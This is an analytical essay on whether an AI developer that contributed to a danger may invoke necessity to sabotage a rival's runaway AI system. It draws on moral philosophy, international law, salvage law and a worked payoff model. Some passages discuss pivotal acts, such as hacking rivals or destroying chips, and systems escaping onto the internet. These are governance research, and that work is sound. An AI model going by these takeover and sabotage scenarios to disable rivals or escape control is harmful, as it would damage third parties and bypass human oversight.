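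The order therefore has exceptions. A developer that contributed little to the danger need not destroy its whole business to spare a reckless rival the loss of one day's revenue. Closing its own project often would not stop the rival's system. It could help, though, if the rival was racing only to keep up or would agree to stop when the developer did.

A rival might object that its contribution to the danger was too small to matter. The encyclopedia describes a man who holds his victim down in a bathtub while 110 paid helpers each pour in a litre of water. A hundred litres are enough to drown her, so no single helper makes a difference. It still seems permissible for her to kill a helper if that is the only way to escape. But the helpers know what the water is for, so a rival that contributed to the danger without realising it would have a stronger objection.

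Bystanders can also lose some of their protection. In *Duty and Liability* (2012), the philosopher Victor Tadros argues that McMahan is wrong to limit liability so strictly to people responsible for the threat. Tadros and others think that someone who refuses to carry out an easy rescue may become liable to bear a much greater burden than the rescue would have required. On that view, a cloud-computing company that had no part in the danger but refused to cut off the rival's dangerous system could lose the protection due to a bystander.

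The difference between liability and a lesser evil also affects who may resist. McMahan thinks a liable person has no right of defence against proportionate harm, but he argues that innocent civilians may shoot down a bomber whose justified raid would kill them. If the developer cuts a hospital's power, the hospital's technicians might likewise be entitled to restore it, even if the developer was right to cut it. McMahan allows for a possible exception if the mission is so important that the civilians must accept their own deaths, and preventing human extinction would probably qualify. This moral view permits more resistance than the usual legal rule, which does not allow force against a justified act.

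### Whether the developer can ask others to accept it

An act can be permissible even if the person doing it is in a poor position to demand that others accept it. Philosophers use the term "standing" for the entitlement to make such demands or to criticise others.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen examined standing to condemn others in *Casting the First Stone* (2006). He began with a remark by Israel's ambassador to Britain that no grievance could justify deliberately attacking civilians, although attacks on soldiers would be "a different matter". Cohen argued that Israel was badly placed to condemn Palestinians for their choice of means if it had helped deprive them of other ways to pursue their grievances. His argument did not show that the attacks were justified, and other people could still condemn them.

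The same reasoning weakens a developer's plea that it had no alternative. Suppose the developer lobbied against a regulator that could have stopped its rival, turned down the rival's offer of a joint pause, and kept quiet about the danger until only a few hours remained. Sabotage may now be the only way to prevent a disaster, but the rival can fairly object that the developer's own choices helped rule out the alternatives.

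Cohen had made a related point in his lectures *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, published in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values. He considers this argument: children should be with their parents, and a kidnapper will not return a child unless the parents pay him, so they should pay. A family friend could offer this argument in good faith, but it is disgraceful coming from the kidnapper, because he is the one refusing to return the child without payment.

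Unlike the kidnapper, who could release the child at any moment, a developer may be unable to undo what it did. It cannot, for example, withdraw a method that its rivals have already learned. The comparison is closer when the developer is still contributing to the danger. If the rival is reckless only because the developer keeps releasing stronger models, the developer could remove the supposed need for sabotage by stopping those releases.

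Rivals may also lack standing to complain. Cohen gives the example of a habitual tax evader who scolds an employee for taking petty cash. A rival that spent years racing to build the same technology is in a similar position if it condemns the developer's recklessness. Critics can face this objection too. A later article that borrows Cohen's title, *Casting the first stone*, argues that Cohen's criticism of Israel was ungrounded and motivated by anger, and that he therefore lacked standing to make it.

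If every participant in the race is partly to blame, they can argue about standing indefinitely without settling whether the data centre should keep running. Someone outside the race can examine the developer's evidence and conclude that the sabotage was right, just as the villagers can want the field burned while refusing to thank the driver. A developer without standing may still be permitted to act, but it owes the people it harms an honest account of how it contributed to the danger, and it cannot expect them to take its word that nothing else would have worked.

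### The argument from being at ground zero

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, has replied to people who ask why a small group should have so much control over humanity's future. He agrees that a competent worldwide collaboration would be better. But he thinks none exists and doubts that a committee would do the job well, so he concludes that preventing a catastrophe falls to whoever happens to be closest to it.

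Soares argues that this group should end the immediate danger and then, rather than rule, hand the larger decisions back to a process that lets people's moral views develop. It should avoid fixing anyone's present values in place, including its own. He draws some confidence from AI alignment researchers, who in his experience want to avoid imposing their own opinions on the future. The researchers' attitudes are weaker evidence about a company, whose managers also answer to investors.

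The obvious reply is that frontier developers put themselves at ground zero. They hired the researchers, bought the chips and competed to get there. They may also have helped prevent the worldwide collaboration that Soares would prefer, by racing ahead of governments or opposing regulation. If so, Cohen's objection applies to their use of the argument.

This reply does not show that developers should do nothing. A lifeguard who chose the job has more reason to save a drowning swimmer than a passerby does. Developers' choice to do this work is a reason for them to bear the burden of stopping the danger, and for others to question whether their judgment is independent. This applies less to an engineer who joined last month, or to an outside security researcher who discovers the danger by accident.

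### Trapped by one's own wrongdoing

An older tradition holds that people can create their own conflicts between duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* traces the idea of such self-imposed dilemmas to the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas and the twentieth-century philosopher Alan Donagan. For example, a person who knowingly makes two conflicting promises will have to break one of them. Donagan does not consider this a defect in morality, because things can naturally go wrong once people break its rules.

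The driver may be in such a trap. He should not destroy the neighbour's crop, and he should not let the village burn because of his carelessness. If he wrongs somebody either way, that would explain why people hesitate to call destroying the crop justified even when they want him to do it.

Aquinas thought that some people who seem bound to do wrong whatever they choose can avoid it. A man who does his duty only to win admiration acts badly, as he would if he neglected it, but he can give up his desire for admiration and do his duty for a better reason. A developer that sees the emergency as a chance to dominate the market could similarly give up that aim, but the danger may remain even then.

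Other philosophers deny that even wrongdoers can face a true dilemma. Thomas Hill argues that past failures matter morally, but that people must still act rightly from each new moment on. This view is more useful to someone who has to act, because telling the driver that he should have repaired his muffler does not help him decide what to do about the fire. Even if Donagan is right that the driver will do wrong either way, burning a field is a much smaller wrong than letting a village burn.

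Acting rightly now does not cancel what the driver owes. The philosopher W. D. Ross thought that someone who breaks a minor promise in order to help a person in need should still make it up to whoever was relying on the promise. The neighbour has a much stronger claim to repayment than that person does, and so might the people a developer harms in preventing a catastrophe.

### The duty to repair

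The driver who started the fire might have to run into a burning house to save a stranger, though a passing hiker normally would not. Ferzan thinks that if Othello were about to shoot Desdemona, Iago might have to step in front of the bullet, because his lies created the danger. She also cites Tadros's view that someone who wrongfully creates a threat must bear the burden of averting it.

A contributor may therefore have a stronger duty than an outsider to act and to accept greater burdens. The duty is stronger still if it contributed wrongfully. A company that contributed lawfully and with reasonable care would probably owe less than a reckless one, but on McMahan's view its choice to take part in a risky activity would still be a reason for it to bear some of the burden.

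Withdrawing from the race may not be enough. In American criminal law, a conspirator who backs out can often escape liability only by also preventing the planned crime. Similarly, a developer whose methods have already reached a dangerous rival would not fulfill its duty just by closing its own laboratory. It might also have to warn the authorities, explain how the rival's system works, or pay to contain it.

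However strong this duty is, it does not give the developer a greater right to harm others. The driver may have to risk his life to save the village, but he may not burn more of the field than the hiker could. Otherwise a person could gain extra permission to damage someone else's property by carelessly starting a fire.

### Whether someone else should act first

If the driver and the hiker both have matches, there are reasons to prefer either one to burn the field. If the hiker does it, the neighbour has more reason to believe that the field had to burn, because the hiker did not help cause the danger and has nothing to hide. But the driver owes the villagers a rescue, and it seems unfair to make the hiker take the physical and legal risks of dealing with a danger the driver helped cause.

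Dividing the work can reconcile these reasons. The hiker could decide whether and where to burn, and the driver could light the fire and accept the risks. In an AI emergency, a government or international body that did little to create the danger could make the decision, and the developer could supply engineers, money and its knowledge of the rival's system.

Few bodies that understand frontier AI had no part in creating the danger, since many governments have funded or promoted the technology. A regulator with a small part in the danger and no commercial stake would still be a better judge than the rival's main competitor. If Yudkowsky is right that only very powerful AI could end the danger, the developer may be the only one with the means to act, but that does not entitle it to decide alone, since it could offer those means to someone else.

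The developer should therefore turn to a less involved actor first if that actor is competent and can respond in time. It cannot reasonably wait three weeks for a government to respond when the system will escape in three hours, unless the developer caused the delay by hiding what it knew. If a government has examined the evidence and refused to act, it may have found that the danger was exaggerated or that the sabotage would do more harm than good. The developer would then need strong evidence that the government was wrong, not just confidence in its own judgment.

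## What each rule would encourage developers to do beforehand

A court judges a necessity claim after the emergency, but developers can read the rule years earlier and plan around it. If a company expects a court to excuse an attack on a rival, it has less reason to avoid creating a danger that might call for one. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when one expects to be spared the consequences. But a rule that allows no excuse gives the only company able to stop a disaster a reason not to act.

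### Boats, docks and Argentina

*Economic "Necessity" in International Law* (2015), by the law professor Alan Sykes, begins with two American cases about boats caught in storms. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), a boat owner tied up at somebody else's dock, the dock owner's servant cast the boat adrift, and the court held the dock owner liable. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), the boat stayed at the dock and damaged it, and the boat's owner had to pay for the damage. Courts in cases like these usually don't consider whether the boat should have been out in such weather. Sykes suspects that a court would object to casting the boat off even if the owner had been foolish to sail, because the people aboard might drown.

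If he is right, boat owners can sail in bad weather and count on other people's docks. A court could discourage this by denying the defence to careless owners, but it would have to find out what each owner knew about the weather and whether the trip was worth the risk. It could instead let every owner use the dock and make them pay for any damage, whether or not they were careless. Owners would then have a reason to consider possible damage to the dock before leaving harbour as well as during the storm, and the court would need much less information.

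Making a shipowner pay for a damaged dock encourages care beforehand because the dock is most of what the shipowner's carelessness puts at risk. A developer's carelessness might endanger millions of people, and the bill for a rival's ruined servers would be tiny compared with that harm. Making the developer pay for the servers would encourage it to choose its method of attack carefully but would do little to discourage the racing that led to the emergency.

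Sykes thinks moral hazard was a serious problem in the Argentine cases. Foreign investors had asked to charge in dollars because they feared that the government would borrow too much and print money. He writes that it "borders on deceit" to promise that protection and then cancel it because unsound policies have wrecked the economy. Two developers could have a similar dispute if they agreed to inspect each other's data centres and promised not to interfere with them. If one restarted the race and then cited the resulting danger as its reason for sabotaging the other, it would break its promise in the very situation the promise was meant to cover.

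Even so, Sykes finds a bar like the one in Article 25 convincing only if it regularly deters reckless conduct, and he calls that hope "fanciful" for Argentina. Bad economic policy mostly hurts ordinary citizens, not the politicians who make it. Developers should be easier to deter in one respect, since the company that takes the risk also earns the profits and would pay the fine. But the executives who chose to race may have sold their shares and left long before a trial.

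He considers three alternatives to a strict bar. A court could decide case by case whether allowing the defence would do more harm than good, though he doubts that judges can tell whether a government had other ways out of a crisis. A second alternative comes from World Trade Organization rules on emergency import limits. A country must phase out such limits, end them within eight years, and then wait as long as they lasted before imposing them again on the same industry. A government that uses the exception on a weak excuse may therefore be unable to use it later, when it needs to.

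A time limit would suit many AI emergencies, because a developer could lock a rival out of its computers for two weeks while a regulator investigated. The waiting period would not suit them, because if a second emergency were real, the public would suffer for the developer's earlier false alarm.

Sykes favours the remaining alternative, which is to defer to the claim of necessity but require compensation after the emergency. He acknowledges that having to pay can discourage useful acts. The law protects officials who destroy a house to make a firebreak from paying for it themselves, because they would otherwise bear the cost of a rescue that benefits other people. The same reasoning partly applies to a developer that saves strangers. Charging the developer for acting in the emergency could make it less willing to act, but charging it for having helped to create the danger need not.

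### A worked illustration

These figures are invented to illustrate how the rules work. A developer can race or hold back, and racing earns it an extra $10 billion. If it races, there is a 20% chance that a rival's system will cause an emergency. If it holds back, the chance falls to 10%. An emergency that nobody stops becomes a catastrophe, which costs the developer $30 billion and the public far more. Only this developer can attack the rival's system, and the attack has a 50% chance of stopping the emergency.

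A developer that held back has not contributed to the danger, so it keeps its necessity defence under every rule. A developer that raced is in a different position under each:

- With no bar, it can attack without paying anything.
- With a full bar, it pays a penalty of $20 billion if it attacks.
- With a conditional permission, it can attack, but it owes a charge for having contributed to the emergency whether it attacks or not.

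Suppose a developer raced and an emergency then arises. Doing nothing costs it $30 billion. Attacking cuts its expected loss to $15 billion, because the attack works half the time. Under the full bar, a $20 billion penalty raises the cost of attacking to $35 billion, so the developer does nothing. Under the conditional permission, it owes the charge whether or not it attacks, so it attacks.

| Rule | Expected value of racing | Expected value of holding back | Developer's choice | What it does in an emergency | Chance of catastrophe |
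|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bar | $7 billion | −$1.5 billion | Race | Attacks | 10% |
| Full bar, $20 billion penalty | $4 billion | −$1.5 billion | Race | Nothing | 20% |
| Conditional permission, $20 billion charge | $3 billion | −$1.5 billion | Race | Attacks | 10% |
| Conditional permission, $50 billion charge | −$3 billion | −$1.5 billion | Hold back | Attacks | 5% |

The full bar gives the worst result here because it stops the rescue without making racing unattractive enough to prevent it. Raising the penalty to $500 billion wouldn't help, since the developer can always avoid the penalty by not attempting the rescue and accepting its own $30 billion loss from the catastrophe. A heavy enough penalty would stop the developer from racing only if the catastrophe would cost it more than about $67 billion. Even then, the bar would work by threatening to leave the developer helpless against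 the catastrophe, and if it raced anyway, everyone else would be too.

The charge has no such limit, because the developer cannot escape it by standing aside. But because an emergency is unlikely, the developer counts only a fifth of the charge when deciding whether to race, so the charge must still be at least $42.5 billion to stop it. A $50 billion charge would bankrupt many companies, and a company cannot pay more than it has. Since most of the conduct that creates the danger is lawful, a legislature would also have to create the charge in advance.

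The model leaves out false alarms. Suppose the rival's system is harmless, but disabling it would bring the developer $5 billion in new business, and the fine for an unnecessary attack is $10 billion. With no bar, the developer keeps the new business even if it is fined, so attacking is profitable on average whenever it has a better than even chance of convincing a court that the danger was real. If it has to hand over the new business whatever the court decides, it can't profit from a false alarm. A full bar also discourages false alarms, but only by developers that contributed to the danger, so others could still attack and hope to convince a court.

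### Developers that expect extinction

A fine will not deter a company that believes everyone is about to die, since nobody would be left to collect it. Such a company will attack under any of these rules, so a bar would prevent few rescues of this kind. The bar might still seem useful for discouraging the race beforehand. A developer that is certain to attack in an emergency cannot plan to avoid the penalty by doing nothing, so a heavy penalty should make racing less attractive.

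But in the illustration, a developer could hold back and still be able to stop the rival. If Yudkowsky is right that stopping other projects takes very powerful AI, only a company that raced can do it. Holding back then leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe, with nobody able to prevent it. Racing leads to an emergency 20% of the time, but the developer stops half of those, so the chance of catastrophe is also 10%. A developer that thought its attack would work 80% of the time would put the chance at 4% if it raced. It would conclude that racing was safer, and any penalty would seem small compared with human extinction.

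The developer's estimate might be wrong. If the attack would work only 30% of the time, racing would raise the chance of catastrophe to 14%. A penalty does not correct that mistake, because the developer sincerely believes it is reducing the danger. Someone outside the company would have to test the estimate before the developer raced.

Senior staff at Anthropic have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and the company has kept building it. The threat of a trial probably won't stop a company that continues despite that risk.

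A government may also find it hard to carry out its threat of punishment. Once a developer has saved a city, prosecutors may decline to charge it, a jury may refuse to convict, or a president may issue a pardon. Developers can foresee this, so a bar on the necessity defense may deter them less than its text suggests.

A full bar would still affect people who are less sure of the danger. An attack needs engineers, and an engineer who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the rival's system is dangerous may refuse to risk prison. The bar would therefore deter rescues most when the emergency is smaller or more doubtful. Some of those rescues would be mistakes, which counts in the bar's favour. But the bar would deter engineers only if their company had contributed to the danger, which has little to do with whether the alarm is false.

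### Whether racing pays in the first place

A legal penalty can more easily deter developers from racing if racing is already a bad choice. *Against racing to AGI* argues that it is, even for a country that cares only about its own interests. The paper describes the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. It then lowers the payoff when both sides race, because racing raises the risk of disasters that would harm the winner too, including loss of control over AI and nuclear war. It also lowers the payoff from racing alone, because being first may not bring lasting dominance when a rival could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres.

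| Situation | Payoffs on the usual view | Payoffs after both corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one side races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both sides race | 2 each | 1 each |

Only the order of these numbers matters. After the corrections, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but it still does better by racing if its rival races. The paper takes no position on how to respond to a rival that is certain to race. It describes such certainty as unrealistic, partly because each side's racing makes the other more likely to race.

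If the same is true of companies, a charge for contributing to an emergency would work best applied to all of them. A developer that expects its rivals to hold back gains nothing by racing, so even a small charge would stop it. Charging every developer would also give each one a reason to expect the others to hold back. If only one country imposed the charge, developers there might still race because they worried about competitors abroad.

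*Against racing to AGI* also denied in 2025 that a race was under way. Its evidence included low government investment in the most advanced systems and staff moving between leading laboratories and countries. A race between companies is harder to deny in 2026, when Anthropic blamed competitive pressure for dropping its promise to pause. A developer that believes its rivals are already racing is in the bottom row of the table, where a small charge is not enough.

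### The harm in planning an attack

Without a bar on invoking necessity for self-created peril, a developer could prepare openly to attack its rivals and tell its lawyers that it was planning for an emergency. Critch argued in 2022 that such plans do harm even if nobody carries them out. He was criticizing the idea that the first company to build safe AGI should use it to shut down every other project by force, for example by hacking their computers or sending tiny robots to destroy their chips.

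He expects the harm to begin with hiring. The company needs staff who will accept a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and other institutions will not want to work with people like that. As the company grows, its employees know one another less well and start to suspect colleagues who question the plan. Once the company has a powerful system, they feel pressure to use it before a competitor can stop them or defend itself, and this haste could increase the danger.

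The plan also leaks, partly because staff change jobs. Rivals learn that the company is willing to invade their property, and they may fear for their safety if an attack goes wrong. They become more desperate to win and take more risks. Critch wants the world to have some way of disabling hardware in an emergency, such as when an AI system has escaped onto the internet, but he objects to AI companies building it. He thinks they should show neutral and influential outsiders what their systems can do and help those outsiders regulate.

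Many commenters on Critch's argument were not convinced. One thought he had listed the drawbacks of planning to act alone without comparing them with the alternative. The commenter believed a company aiming to act alone was far more likely to succeed than one trying to get the major governments to act together, even after allowing for rivals' reactions. Critch replied that nobody can separate the act from the years of hostile intentions that lead up to it.

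The same commenter doubted that demonstrations would persuade governments. Governments had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even though its danger is much easier to understand than AI's and there is less money in it. Yudkowsky challenged Critch to start with the easier task of getting that research banned. A year or so later, the commenter conceded that governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI development and that the earlier comment deserved somewhat less credit.

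Others thought that companies already had so many reasons to race that such a plan would add little incentive. One suggested a milder norm, under which nobody would set out to perform a pivotal act, but well-meaning people who found themselves able to perform one would do so. Well-meaning developers would then have no need to race, because each would be happy for another to gain that ability first. This would require a good deal of trust between competitors.

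Another objection also supports Critch's conclusion. If a company destroyed the world's AI chips, governments would treat it as an enemy and rebuild the factories. To make the destruction last, the company would have to be able to resist every army or take over the government. One commenter doubted that this would be any easier than persuading governments.

None of this is evidence of how rivals have behaved, and Critch said in 2022 that the leading laboratories did not hold this philosophy. But his argument points to a harm that was missing from the worked illustration. If the law let contributors attack freely, every developer would have to assume that its rivals were preparing to. It would spend more on hiding and defending its projects, which would make a real emergency harder for outsiders to notice and stop. A full bar would not remove the fear entirely, because a company convinced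 of the danger might plan an attack in secret. A conditional permission could reduce the fear by requiring an outside body to hold the attack tools or approve their use, so that no developer had a reason to build its own.

### When everyone who could help has contributed

Suppose three frontier developers have been racing for five years when a fourth loses control of its system. Only the three have the skill to stop the system, and all of them published methods that it used. Under a strict bar, none of them can lawfully act. With no bar, all three can, and the company that raced hardest probably has the best tools. After the emergency, that company may have the public's gratitude and one fewer competitor.

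A court could try to avoid both results by barring only the largest contributor from invoking necessity. Each developer would then have a reason to contribute less than the others, which might slow the race a little. But the largest contributor may be the only one able to act in time, and the companies would have to work out who contributed most during the emergency, when each would have a reason to blame the others.

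Alternatively, the bar could lapse whenever nobody uninvolved in creating the danger could help. That would save the people at risk, but it would also reward a developer for making itself indispensable. The company could hire away government experts, keep its safety tools secret, or refuse to train outsiders to use them. In an emergency, it could then truthfully say that nobody else was able to help.

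A strict bar does much less harm if an outside rescuer exists. If a public body already had the staff and equipment to disable a runaway system, as Critch would like, barring the developers from acting would not leave anyone to die. The government would have to create that body before the emergency, and developers would need a reason to help it. They would have one if their permission to act depended on having shared their tools and knowledge with it in advance.

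### Countries that warm the planet and then cool it

Lawyers have considered a similar problem in solar geoengineering, deliberately cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight away. The method they discuss most is spraying particles into the stratosphere. This might harm other countries, for example by changing India's monsoon, so a government that tried it might plead necessity.

Reichwein (2015) and co-authors doubt that the plea would succeed. They reason that the entire community of states has at least partly caused global warming, so the state that sprays the particles has contributed to the emergency. Read strictly, this reasoning leaves no eligible rescuer, as in the case of the three developers. They do not distinguish between high and low emitters, but the International Law Commission's requirement that a contribution be "sufficiently substantial" suggests that the difference matters.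 Unlike a country that had burned coal for a century, a small island state could call its emissions incidental.

Other legal writers focus on different elements of the defence. Sadat, in *Challenges in Governing Solar Radiation Management (SRM) through Principle of No-Harm*, expects that states might defend geoengineering as necessity but notes disagreement about whether climate change is a grave and imminent peril, and does not discuss the acting state's own emissions. Corbett (2022), in *The Climate Emergency and Solar Geoengineering*, defends the idea of a climate emergency but warns against declaring one hastily.

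The moral hazard is much the same as in AI. If high emitters could plead necessity, they would have less reason to cut their emissions, because they could go on burning coal and spray particles later to cool the planet. Barring them from the plea would remove that hope. A bar would also do less harm than in AI, because cooling the planet does not take a high emitter, whereas stopping a frontier project may take a frontier developer. Martin and Moore explain that many states, and even some private actors, could afford to spray particles.

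They see this as a danger because acting alone is cheap and brings quick benefits, the risks fall on everybody, and existing international law does little to prevent it. Denying the necessity plea to those who contributed to the peril would not help with a low emitter that acted rashly. The island state's low emissions would not make its calculations about the monsoon any more reliable, just as a small AI company may have contributed nothing to the race and still misjudge a rival's system.

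Geoengineering also shows where time limits fail. The particles do not stay up for long, so a state has to keep spraying. If it stopped suddenly after years of strong cooling, temperatures would rise much faster than if the state had never sprayed. Reichwein and co-authors point out that a court would normally order a state to end an unlawful act, but that ending this one could cause further damage.

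A developer could create the same difficulty if it used an AI system to keep every rival project disabled for years. If that system were switched off, the projects might all restart at once, before anyone had prepared for them. A developer that foresaw this would have less to fear from a court, because even a judge who rejected its necessity claim might be unwilling to order it to switch the system off.

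## Setting conditions and compensation when a contributor acts

A legislature could let a developer attack a rival's system to stop a catastrophe the developer helped create, and still make it pay for the damage, suspend its own research or give up what it gained. Existing law sets similar conditions on acting in other emergencies. Maritime courts have the most experience with rescuers who were partly to blame.

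### What remains owed after a successful plea

Article 27 of the 2001 articles on state responsibility covers what a state may still owe after pleading necessity. The plea suspends the state's duty only while the emergency lasts. If the danger eases gradually, the International Law Commission expects the state to resume whatever part of its duty it can. If a government locked a foreign laboratory out of its own computers because of one experiment, the government would have to restore access to the other work once it had isolated that experiment.

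Article 27 also leaves open whether the state must pay for "any material loss" it caused. In the dams case, Hungary accepted that it would have to. The Commission explains that without this possibility, a state could make an innocent country bear the cost of protecting the state's own interests. The article leaves it to the states involved to settle when payment is due and how much.

These terms apply only to a state whose plea succeeds. A state that contributed substantially to the danger cannot plead necessity under Article 25, so it has broken the law and must stop the act and make full reparation. A conditional permission would fall between these positions by letting a contributor act, but on heavier terms than an outsider.

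### The steamship at the dock

*Vincent v. Lake Erie* shows how a person can owe money for doing the right thing. On the night of 27 November 1905, the steamship *Reynolds* finished unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, in a storm with winds of 50 miles an hour. The crew signalled for a tug but could not get one, so they kept the ship tied up, replacing the ropes as they wore through, while the waves threw it against the dock. The dock's owners sued for $1,200, and a jury awarded them $500.

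In *R. C. Vincent and Another v. Lake Erie Transportation Company* (1910), the Supreme Court of Minnesota agreed that the crew had acted prudently but upheld the award against the shipowner. The shipowner had to pay because the crew had deliberately kept the ship tied to the dock, which saved the ship but damaged the dock. If the ropes had snapped without negligence and the ship had drifted into another dock, the shipowner would have owed nothing. The court compared the case to a starving man who may take food without guilt but should pay for it when he can. Judge Lewis dissented, arguing that if the crew had taken due care, the damage was an unavoidable accident.

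A developer that wrecks a rival's servers also causes the damage deliberately, so the same reasoning would make it pay even if the attack was justified. But unlike the shipowner, who was saving its own property, a developer might be saving millions of strangers. The court added that when the public needs private property in an emergency, someone must compensate the owner. This supports having taxpayers bear some of the cost of a rescue that benefits everyone, though less strongly if the rescuer helped cause the danger.

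The ruling is less clear about losses without physical damage. Sykes doubts that a boat owner would owe rent for sheltering at a dock without damaging it. He thinks charging no rent makes economic sense if the dock's owner had no other use for the space. A rival locked out of its computers for two weeks would have been using them, so it should be able to claim for lost business even if no server is damaged.

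### Rescuers at fault

A salvor is someone who saves a ship or cargo in danger in return for a reward from the owners. The main salvage treaty, the *1989 International Convention on Salvage*, came into force in 1996, according to a summary by the United Nations shipping agency (IMO, *International Convention on Salvage*). Under Article 18 of the treaty, a salvor may lose "the whole or part" of its payment to the extent that its own fault made the rescue necessary or more difficult.

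In December 2001, tugs lost hold of an offshore rig, the *Key Singapore*, in bad weather in the eastern Mediterranean and spent days getting it back under control. According to the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime cases, an arbitrator found the tug company 40% at fault, partly because its crews had not let out enough towline, so he cut its claim from $3 million to $1.8 million. A second arbitrator put its fault at 50%, which would leave $1.5 million of the same claim, and a court upheld his finding. The court weighed each side's fault by how much it had helped cause the danger and how blameworthy it was.

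An older case shows why reducing a contributor's reward may be better than barring it. In 1935 the liner *Empress of Britain* collided with the *Kafiristan* in the Gulf of St Lawrence. The *Beaverford*, owned by the same company as the liner, towed the damaged *Kafiristan* for about 160 kilometres. The parties later agreed that the liner was 75% to blame. The lower courts refused the company any reward, reasoning that nobody may profit from their own wrong, but the House of Lords reversed them. Lord Macmillan imagined a captain who refuses to help a sinking ship because another of his employer's vessels hit it and he could not recover even his expenses.

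Lord Wright's solution, as the CML CMI Database summarises it, was to award the salvage money and then count it among the losses from the collision. The company would bear 75% of its own reward, so it would in effect keep £1,000 of a £4,000 reward. He relied partly on the salvage contract but thought the result was also right in principle.

The *Beaverford* itself was not involved in the collision, and earlier cases had denied any reward to a ship that was. Lord Wright doubted that rule but did not overturn it. A developer that itself helped create the danger is more like the liner than the *Beaverford*, so Article 18 is the better model.

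Salvage law, however, is a guide only to dividing money. Salvors usually work with the owner's agreement, and the Convention denies them payment if the owner reasonably forbids the rescue. A rival would almost certainly forbid an attack on its data centre. The Convention also provides no payment for work that a salvor had contracted to do before the danger arose. By the same reasoning, a developer with a duty to help contain the danger should not expect a reward for doing so.

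### Sharing the loss first and arguing about fault later

Under the maritime rule of general average, everyone whose property survives a voyage shares the cost of anything sacrificed to save it. Comité Maritime International's *CMI Guidelines Relating to General Average* (2022) give the example of a ship and three cargoes, each worth 1,000. If the crew throws cargo B overboard to save the rest, the shipowner and the three cargo owners each bear 250 of the loss, so B's owner receives 750 from the others.

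Suppose the shipowner's carelessness had put the ship in danger. Most shipping contracts adopt the *York-Antwerp Rules 2016* (2016) or an earlier version. Under Rule D, the parties still share the loss despite the fault, so B's owner still receives 750, but the rule preserves any claim against the party at fault. If the contract makes the shipowner liable for its carelessness, each cargo owner can recover its 250 from the shipowner, which then bears the whole 1,000.

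Rule D also preserves defences. If the crew had instead wrecked the ship on a beach to save the cargo, the shipowner would normally collect 750 from the cargo owners, but they could refuse to pay if the shipowner's fault had caused the danger.

Something similar happened after the container ship *CMA CGM Libra* ran aground while leaving Xiamen in China. Krebs, in *English Carriage of Goods by Sea Law*, puts the cost of saving the ship and cargo at about $13 million. Over 90% of the cargo interests paid their share. The rest refused, and they won in the UK Supreme Court's *Alize 1954 and another (Appellants) v Allianz Elementar Versicherungs AG and others* (2021) because the ship had set out with a defective plan for its route.

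Companies can also agree on the effect of fault before a voyage. Under the usual American rule, a shipowner at fault cannot collect contribution from the cargo owners, but a standard contract term called the New Jason Clause reverses this. *Law and Practice of General Average and Salvage in Carriage of Goods* (2024) concludes that the clause would make cargo owners contribute even if the *Dali*, the ship that brought down a Baltimore bridge in 2024, was at fault. The *General Average Clause* from BIMCO, a shipping trade association, similarly requires cargo owners to pay when the master, pilot or crew made the mistake.

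Frontier developers could sign such an agreement with one another, but it would not bind outsiders, such as a hospital that lost power. They also could not copy the York-Antwerp Rules word for word, because those rules exclude pollution damage and indirect losses such as lost markets. Indirect losses might make up most of the harm in an AI emergency.

### Stopping its own comparable work

If a rival's experiment was dangerous enough to justify sabotage, a similar experiment at the developer's own laboratory is probably dangerous too. The developer should have to suspend it until someone independent has checked it. This would stop the developer from adding to the danger and make it harder to use an emergency to get ahead.

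The nearest legal model is Article 30, which requires a state to stop an unlawful act and, where circumstances require, to guarantee that it will not happen again. The International Law Commission gives the example of repeated demonstrations against the American embassy in Moscow in 1964 and 1965. In response, President Johnson said that regret and compensation were no substitute for adequate protection. A rival whose servers a competitor has destroyed may also want protection against another attack as well as compensation. But Article 30 applies to unlawful conduct, and AI research is mostly lawful, so a legislature would have to create this duty or the developer would have to accept it in advance.

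The developer could evade the condition by renaming its project or dividing it among several teams. The order should therefore describe the dangerous activity, such as letting AI systems design their successors without human supervision, rather than name a project. A third company might also continue the same work and overtake them both. A court could not prevent that by restraining the developer alone, so a regulator would need power to suspend the activity across the industry.

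The suspension should not normally cover products already on sale unless they pose the same danger. A company that has committed to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power could go bankrupt if it lost all its income, and then it could not compensate anyone.

### Giving up what it gained

Compensation is based on what other people lost, which may be less than the developer gained. Suppose an attack destroys $2 billion of a rival's hardware, and the rival's customers then bring the developer $5 billion in extra profit. After paying for the hardware, the developer is still $3 billion better off, and it would have to give up that amount too for the profit to be removed. Similarly, under American trade-secret law, a thief can owe its remaining profit as well as the owner's loss.

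The money could compensate bystanders or fund a public emergency team instead of going to the rival, which may have behaved recklessly. A company should be able to afford this condition, since it gives up only what it gained, but a court would have to freeze the money before the company spent it. Executives who sold shares after the attack could keep their profits unless the law also applied to them.

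If a developer disabled a rival, it would be hard to tell which of the rival's customers would have switched to the developer anyway. A technical lead is even harder to give up. If disabling the rival put the developer six months ahead, the obvious remedy would be to share its technology with competitors, but that could spread the danger. A regulator could instead delay the developer's next model by six months. That would help third companies that had raced just as hard, so the regulator might have to restrict them too.

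### Disclosing the evidence and its own part

A developer should have to disclose why it believed the danger was real, how it got that information, and what it did to help create the danger. An outside body could then check for a false alarm, work out the developer's contribution, and warn others about similar systems.

In general average, Rule E of the *York-Antwerp Rules 2016* requires anyone claiming a contribution to prove their loss, and all parties to supply details of the value of their property. If they do not do so within 12 months, the average adjuster, an independent professional who divides the loss, can estimate the figures. The parties then have two months to challenge the estimate, and can do so only on the ground that it is manifestly incorrect. A regulator could likewise estimate a developer's contribution if the company withheld its records.

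Twelve months would be far too long to delay disclosing evidence that a similar system might escape tomorrow. The developer should disclose that evidence before attacking, if there is time, and otherwise within hours. It could disclose its own history within weeks.

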